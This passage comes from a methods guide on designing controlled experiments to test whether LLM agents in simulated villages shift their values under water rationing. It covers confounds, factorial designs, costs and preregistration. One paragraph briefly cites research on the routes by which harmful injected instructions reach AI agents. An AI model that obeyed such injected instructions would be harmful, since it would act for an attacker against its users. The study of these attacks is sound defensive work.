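Post-training has several stages, and which one matters most depends on the outcome being measured. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on example replies largely set the values a model expressed, and later training on preferred replies changed them little. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), the second stage mattered more for advice that had to respect a practical constraint while comforting someone in distress. OLMo-2 failed in 52% of these cases both before and after the first stage, and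 in 14% after the second. Testing the model from every published stage shows where a response to rationing appears.

The main practical difficulty is that pretrained-only models lack the format for calling software tools. Every such model in *ContractBench* (2026) scored 0% on tasks that required tools, so a village running on one might record only failed actions. Prompts in chat format also produced gibberish from the small model in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026).

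It is safer to give the pretrained-only model a saved record as plain text than to run it in the live village. The record ends with a probe question and two possible answers, and the experimenter reads the probability the model assigns to each. The post-trained version should get exactly the same text. Huang and Cai used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels for both versions and flagged any version that failed simple questions with known answers. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), only the post-trained models received instructions to simulate a user, so the comparison does not separate the effect of training from that of the prompt.

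If the pretrained-only version shifts, post-training isn't necessary for the shift. The events may not have changed a settled value, though, because the model may simply be continuing the diary as a thirsty villager would.

### Unequal tests

A month of memories may fit into one model's context window but not another's. If the harness then drops the oldest notes, or the persona prompt, the two models receive different experiences. Goyal and Ray chose histories that fit both models' context windows with at least 4,096 tokens to spare. Models also split text into tokens differently, so a common limit should be set in characters and be low enough to fit the smallest window.

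Refusals alone can shift a model's average score. Suppose a probe has five mild questions that average 80 and five harsh ones that average 40, for an overall average of 60. If a model refuses the harsh questions after rationing and the harness skips them, its average rises to 80 even though its answers to the mild questions haven't changed. The experimenter should report refusals for each model and arm, and repeat the analysis on the questions that every model answered in both arms. Hossain and colleagues restricted their main comparison in the same way, to 1,133 of 1,195 items.

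A model that starts near the top of the scale may appear unresponsive. Suppose an agent's probability of choosing to share is 0.70 in one model and 0.97 in another, and rationing lowers the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by 0.44 in both. The first probability falls by ten points, to 0.60, and the second by less than two, to 0.954. This is an interaction of about eight points that disappears when the effects are measured in log-odds. Huang and Cai used log-odds to compare questions for this reason. Neither scale is the correct one for values, so a study should report both and use a pilot to pick questions that no model answers the same way almost every time.

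Company updates to hosted models can also distort a comparison with fresh agents, and they are hard to spot from outside. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies in *Silent Updates*. All offered model names tied to a dated or numbered version, but only two published a central list of which version each general name pointed to. None let outsiders confirm that the model being served was the one in its published safety tests.

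Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 hosted models for over four months. Every hour they sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, so choosing an open model does not protect against changes when someone else hosts it. The test costs about 14 cents a year per model, but under a quarter of the services they tried return the probabilities it needs.

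If only model A is updated between its rationed and ordinary runs, the effect of the update looks like an interaction between model and experience, so the experimenter should run both arms of every model at the same time. With open-weight models, the experimenter can prevent such updates by keeping one copy of the weights on a private server for the whole study.

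## Combining the controls in one study

No single control deals with all four rival explanations: chance, the persona prompt, the harness and the base model. The table shows how each design handles each explanation. "Removed" means the explanation can no longer produce the result, "measured" means the design shows how much of the result the explanation accounts for, and "untouched" means the explanation could still account for all of it.

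| Design | Chance | Persona prompt | Harness | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after, one village | Untouched: one history | Untouched: it may take hold late | Untouched: nothing to compare | Untouched: nothing to compare |
| Fresh agents | Measured: for answers, not histories | Measured: shows if the persona took hold | Measured: last prompt's wording only | Untouched: habits need time to show |
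| Idle village | Untouched: still one history per arm | Removed: late settling cancels | Removed: if equal in both villages | Removed: if equal in both villages |
| Repeated worlds | Measured: spread between worlds | Untouched: same prompt each time | Untouched: same software each time | Untouched: same model each time |
| No memory, then filler | Untouched: copies share one history | Untouched: prompt stays in place | Measured: separates length from content | Measured: reaction to long prompts |
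| Exchanged memories | Untouched: notes record one history | Measured: if the host's persona differs | Measured: if reflections move separately | Untouched: same model |
| Altered replays | Measured: by unaltered replays | Removed: late settling cancels | Removed: if equal in both branches | Removed: if equal in both branches |
| No persona, or an opposed one | Untouched: needs repeats | Measured: effect with and without it | Untouched: same software | Measured: shows the default character |
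| Changed or second harness | Untouched: needs repeats | Untouched: same characters | Measured: effect under each version | Untouched: same model |
| Several base models | Untouched: needs repeats | Untouched: same characters | Untouched: all share it | Measured: effect in each model |

If agents act out hardship, they do so only in the arm with the events, so the subtractions in the rows for idle villages and replays don't remove the effect of that acting from the result. Detecting it requires changing the persona.

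### Where the 12 points go

The idle village had an ordinary water supply and a quiet month. A rationed village is busier, with market days, newcomers and disputes as well as the shortage. To separate the shortage from the bustle, the experimenter adds a third arm, a village with plenty of water and the same calendar of other events. The average scores for sharing are:

| Condition | Score | Step | What the step adds |
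|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 70 | | |
| Final prompt, no memories | 67 | −3 | The last day's situation and wording |
| Final prompt, filler | 65 | −2 | A long prompt, whatever it contains |
| After 30 idle days | 64 | −1 | Ordinary memories, surveys and reflections |
| After 30 days with plenty of water | 62 | −2 | A busy social life |
| After 30 days of rationing | 58 | −4 | Rationing and everything that follows from it |

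The steps add up to the whole fall:

58 − 70 = −3 − 2 − 1 − 2 − 4 = −12

Only the last four points are due to rationing, so a before-and-after study would have reported three times the real effect. The earlier comparison with the idle village gave six points because it included two that were due to a busier life.

With nine worlds per arm and a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for the effect of rationing runs from about −7 to −1. The interval for the busy social life runs from −5 to +1, so this study could not show that the social life had any effect.

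### Why the order of the steps matters

The 67 and 65 come from the rationed village's last prompt, which shows a nearly empty tank. Filler in the idle village's last prompt gave 66. With 66 in place of 65, the first two steps total four points instead of five, and the idle month accounts for two instead of one. Rationing's four points don't change, because they are the difference between two complete villages.

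The order in which the changes are made matters more when an effect is split further. In the memory exchange, an idle villager with a full tank scored 64 and a rationed one with an empty tank scored 58. Swapping in the rationed villager's memories first lowers the score to 62, and emptying the tank then lowers it to 58, so memory accounts for two of the six points. Emptying the tank first lowers the score to 63, and swapping the memories then lowers it to 58, so memory accounts for five.

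The personality experiment by Zheng, Luo and Luu shows the same problem in real data. Some agents received a private briefing on the budget, some talked for 30 rounds, some did both and some did neither. In the workforce scenario, agents with both drifted by 0.65 more than agents with neither, and that total splits in two ways:

| Order | Effect of briefing | Effect of talking |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing first | −0.27 | +0.91 |
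| Talking first | +0.26 | +0.38 |

The briefing seems to reduce drift in one order and increase it in the other. The arm with neither had only three runs, so part of the disagreement may be due to chance.

*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on bank forecasts, describes a remedy called the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of changing the factors. For the exchanged memories, this gives (−2 − 5) / 2 = −3.5 for memory and (−4 − 1) / 2 = −2.5 for the tank. These are the same as the main effects from the exchange, and no actual villager shows either of them.

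The experimenter can instead leave the joint effect undivided. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) illustrates this with instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so it makes no sense to credit the pleasure of drinking it to whichever went into the cup last. For the village, the experimenter would report −2 for memory alone, −1 for the tank alone and −3 for their joint effect. This is usually the better choice for a value study, since it shows that memories of rationing matter most while the shortage lasts.

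### What the study costs

Only three arms need full worlds: idle, plenty and rationing. With nine worlds per arm, 20 agents and one model call per agent on each of 30 days, the total is

3 × 9 × 20 × 30 = 16,200 calls

One call a day is the minimum. Zheng, Luo and Luu used four calls per agent per round, including one to update memory, and at that rate the villages would need 64,800 calls. Their 56 main runs, 40 of which included conversation, took about 90 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

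Most other controls probe saved copies rather than rerunning a village. If the model answers the whole probe in one reply, testing the nine rationed worlds with no memory takes 180 calls, and testing them with filler takes another 180. Asking each of the ten questions to a separate copy raises each figure to 1,800, which is still only a third of the calls needed to run an arm.

Replays require more calls. Resuming a village from the morning of day 12 takes 380 calls, so replaying each of nine worlds twice, once altered and once unaltered, takes 6,840 calls. Repeating the plenty and rationing arms on a second base model takes 10,800.

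Checkpoints take little storage. In *RippleCP* (2026), a study of coding agents, they averaged 14 megabytes and took about four seconds to save and ten to restore. At that size, saving 27 villages daily would take about 11 gigabytes in total. However, those checkpoints left out the state of running programs, which a faithful replay may need.

### What to buy first on a small budget

The experimenter should start by probing fresh agents repeatedly on day 0. This takes a few hundred model calls and shows how noisy the probe is and whether the agents express their assigned values. If they don't, the experimenter should fix the prompts before running any village.

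The plenty and rationing arms come next, because the main result is the difference between them. Dropping the idle arm saves 5,400 calls and loses only the comparison between a quiet month and a busy one. Halving each village from twenty agents to ten saves almost as much. If the intraclass correlation is 0.3, each arm then needs ten worlds instead of nine, so the two arms need 6,000 calls instead of 10,800. However, a village of ten may behave differently from one of twenty.

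The no-memory and filler copies should come next, followed by two inexpensive tests of the harness and the model: sending a neutral reflection prompt to saved agents, and giving the saved event logs to a second model. Replays, new personas in live villages and a second harness can wait until there is an effect worth explaining.

### Testing several factors in few runs

A factorial experiment varies several factors at once. Four factors that are each on or off give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A fractional factorial design runs only a carefully chosen subset of them.

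*MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) used such a design on memory. It measured risk-adjusted return, not values. The agent manages an investment portfolio, and before each decision it retrieves four notes from its past, such as short lessons. The harness then has the model draft the decision eight times: once with no notes, once with all four, and once with each of the six possible pairs. Each note is present in four drafts and absent from the other four, so its contribution is calculated as the average result with it minus the average result without it.

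Other agents of this kind credit a note with the result of every decision that used it. Wu and colleagues found that this credit mostly follows the market, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and barely reflects what the note contributed. This is the same mistake as crediting rationing with all 12 points. Comparing drafts from the same day removes the market's effect, because every draft faces the same market.

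A villager's memory can serve as the four factors: the event log, the reflections, the rewritten profile and the neighbours' messages. Filler replaces each missing layer, except that the original profile replaces the rewritten one. Suppose the eight copies score as follows:

| Real layers in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 65 |
| Log and reflections | 60 |
| Log and profile | 60 |
| Log and messages | 64 |
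| Reflections and profile | 59 |
| Reflections and messages | 61 |
| Profile and messages | 61 |
| All four | 58 |

The effect of the reflections is

(60 + 59 + 61 + 58) / 4 − (65 + 60 + 64 + 61) / 4 = 59.5 − 62.5 = −3

The same calculation gives −3 for the profile, −1 for the log and 0 for the messages.

Because the design leaves out some combinations, the experimenter can't separate certain effects, a problem called aliasing. To see whether reflections and profile interact, the experimenter compares the copies that have both or neither (65, 64, 59 and 58) with the copies that have just one. But those four copies are also the ones that have both or neither of the log and the messages, so either pair could be interacting. The experimenter can find out which by running two extra copies, one with only reflections and one with only the profile. If both score 61, each layer alone lowers the score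 by four, and separate effects would bring the copy with both layers down to 57. That copy scores 59, so the two layers partly duplicate each other.

Each single effect is also mixed with the joint effect of the other three factors. Where Wu and colleagues ran all 16 combinations, this mixing added 13 to 17% to the noise variance, and estimates from the half design correlated with those from the full design at 0.76 to 0.86. The half design is therefore accurate enough to find the layers that matter, but not to rank two layers with similar effects.

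The same method works for whole villages. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) varied five features of small language models in 16 of the 32 possible combinations, with two training runs each. Those 16 combinations make it possible to estimate the effect of each feature and the interaction between each pair separately. A village study could vary rationing, persona, reflection prompt, event wording and importance scores. Two worlds per combination would take 19,200 calls. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the study could detect a 3-point effect of rationing, or a 6-point difference in that effect between two reflection prompts.

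Testing only a fraction of the possible combinations of controls reduces the number of combinations to run, but it doesn't reduce the number of simulated worlds needed for the same precision. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) cites a finding that a fractional and a full design with the same number of units are equally precise when each effect is the same for every unit. Fractional designs also rely on complicated interactions being small. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) measured task performance under all 32 combinations of five agent components. The components' individual effects explained 91.6% of the variance, but some components that lowered performance on their own improved it in particular combinations. It is therefore wise to run any combination that the study's conclusion depends on. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight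 Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) ran eight of 16 combinations, used the results to predict which of the 16 would be best, and then ran that one too because it was not among the eight.

### What to fix in advance

With this many arms, copies and questions, an experimenter who chooses the analysis after seeing the results can nearly always find an effect. The experimenter therefore needs to write down five choices before running the first village.

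The first step is to settle the probe's questions, the days it runs, the number of copies and the scoring code. The probe should include some questions that rationing cannot affect. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls these negative control outcomes. They are useful because a model fills in details the persona leaves open to fit the rest of the prompt. After a technical conversation about exercise, for example, it may simulate a 30-year-old man as a serious athlete. The two arms then contain different people, and the difference between them is not an effect of the conversation.

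Maria's prompt says nothing about her childhood, so the experimenter can ask her copies whether she grew up poor. If 30% say yes in the plenty villages and 50% in the rationed ones, the shortage has changed the past that the model fills in for her. Lin and colleagues measure this difference with the total variation distance, which is 0.2 here. Chance alone keeps that distance above zero, so the experimenter should compare it with the distance between two batches from the same arm. To reduce the problem, Lin and colleagues write the missing fact into the persona in both arms and run the study again. This works best for facts that are related to both the events and the outcome. Adding irrelevant facts can make the problem worse.

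Next is the main contrast, which for the village is the average signed change in rationed worlds minus the average in plenty worlds on day 30, with the world as the unit of analysis. Ng and colleagues provide a useful model, a list that pairs each hypothesis with the comparison required to test it. For instance, testing whether pressure matters more than time requires comparing scarcity with abundance or idleness, and testing whether history matters requires comparing a sudden shock with a gradual one.

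The study needs exclusion rules for deaths, refusals, failed calls and personas that never took hold. Whether a persona took hold should be judged only on day-0 answers. Exclusion rules can determine the result, as the treatment of failed questions did in the memory ablation by Son and colleagues. A world should never be excluded because its result is in the opposite direction. *RippleCP* repeated its unstable comparisons and kept every result.

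The plan should also include rules for when a result will not count. Pakhomov and Nijkamp wanted to rank the routes by which harmful instructions reach agents. Before looking at outcomes, they decided that a ranking needed at least three kinds of route. Only two remained, so they dropped the ranking, although one route accounted for 84.9% of the successful attacks. That route also accounted for 84.6% of the test tasks, so its share of successful attacks mostly reflected how the benchmark was built.

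The last choice is how to correct for multiple tests. If there is only one main contrast, it can keep the full 5% threshold, and Holm's correction then covers the secondary tests. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a further safeguard, which is to preregister the analysis for a model that hasn't been released yet, so that nobody can have tuned the analysis to that model.

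A study may also end before all its planned runs are done. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) registered 242 combinations but ran 167, mainly because its access to the model was limited, and it published a list of the differences. Running the villages in sets, one from each arm, keeps the comparison balanced if the money runs out.

### When the controls disagree

Requiring every control to reach significance is too strict. If three independent tests each have 80% power, a real effect will reach significance in all three only 51% of the time. A better rule is to require significance only for the main contrast, and to count another control against it only if that control's interval excludes the main estimate. For example, if the main estimate is −4, an effect of −2 in a second harness with an interval from −5 to +1 doesn't contradict it, because the interval includes −4.

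A difference can appear against one baseline but not another. Zheng, Luo and Luu also measured how consistently agents worded their position. In the community-grant scenario, agents that were briefed and then talked were more consistent than agents that did neither, but no more consistent than agents that were only briefed, so the experimenters did not count this as an effect of interaction. Likewise, if an effect in the village appears against the idle arm but not the plenty arm, it is not an effect of rationing.

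An effect can appear in the comparison with replays but not in the comparison with filler. Suppose removing the theft raises Maria's score well above her scores in the unaltered replays, yet her real notes and filler give the same score. The theft did change the outcome, but apparently not through the content of her notes. It may have affected her score by changing her present situation, such as leaving her barrel empty, or by making her memory longer. The harness may also have failed to retrieve the relevant notes during the probe, so the experimenter should check the saved prompts first. If the notes were there, the experimenter can then give each branch filler of the same length as its own memory. Until then, the result supports the claim that the theft changed Maria's score, but not that remembering it did.

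Conversely, if real notes lower the score by seven points compared with filler, but agents from rationed and plenty villages score the same, then village life changes the answers and the shortage has no additional effect.

If an effect disappears with a neutral reflection prompt, the finding applies only to agents that reflect using the original prompt. If results on the negative controls change, the experimenter should fix the persona and rerun both arms before interpreting the main contrast.

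An effect that appears in only one model needs the most follow-up. Suppose rationing lowers the score by four points in model A and by none in model C, with nine worlds in every combination. The difference between the models has a standard error of 2.0 and a p-value of 0.054, so it may still be chance. Doubling the number of worlds gives a fair test. If the difference holds, the claim should name model A rather than report a two-point average, which describes neither model. The next runs should then use close relatives of model A, including a pretrained-only version, to find where the response begins.
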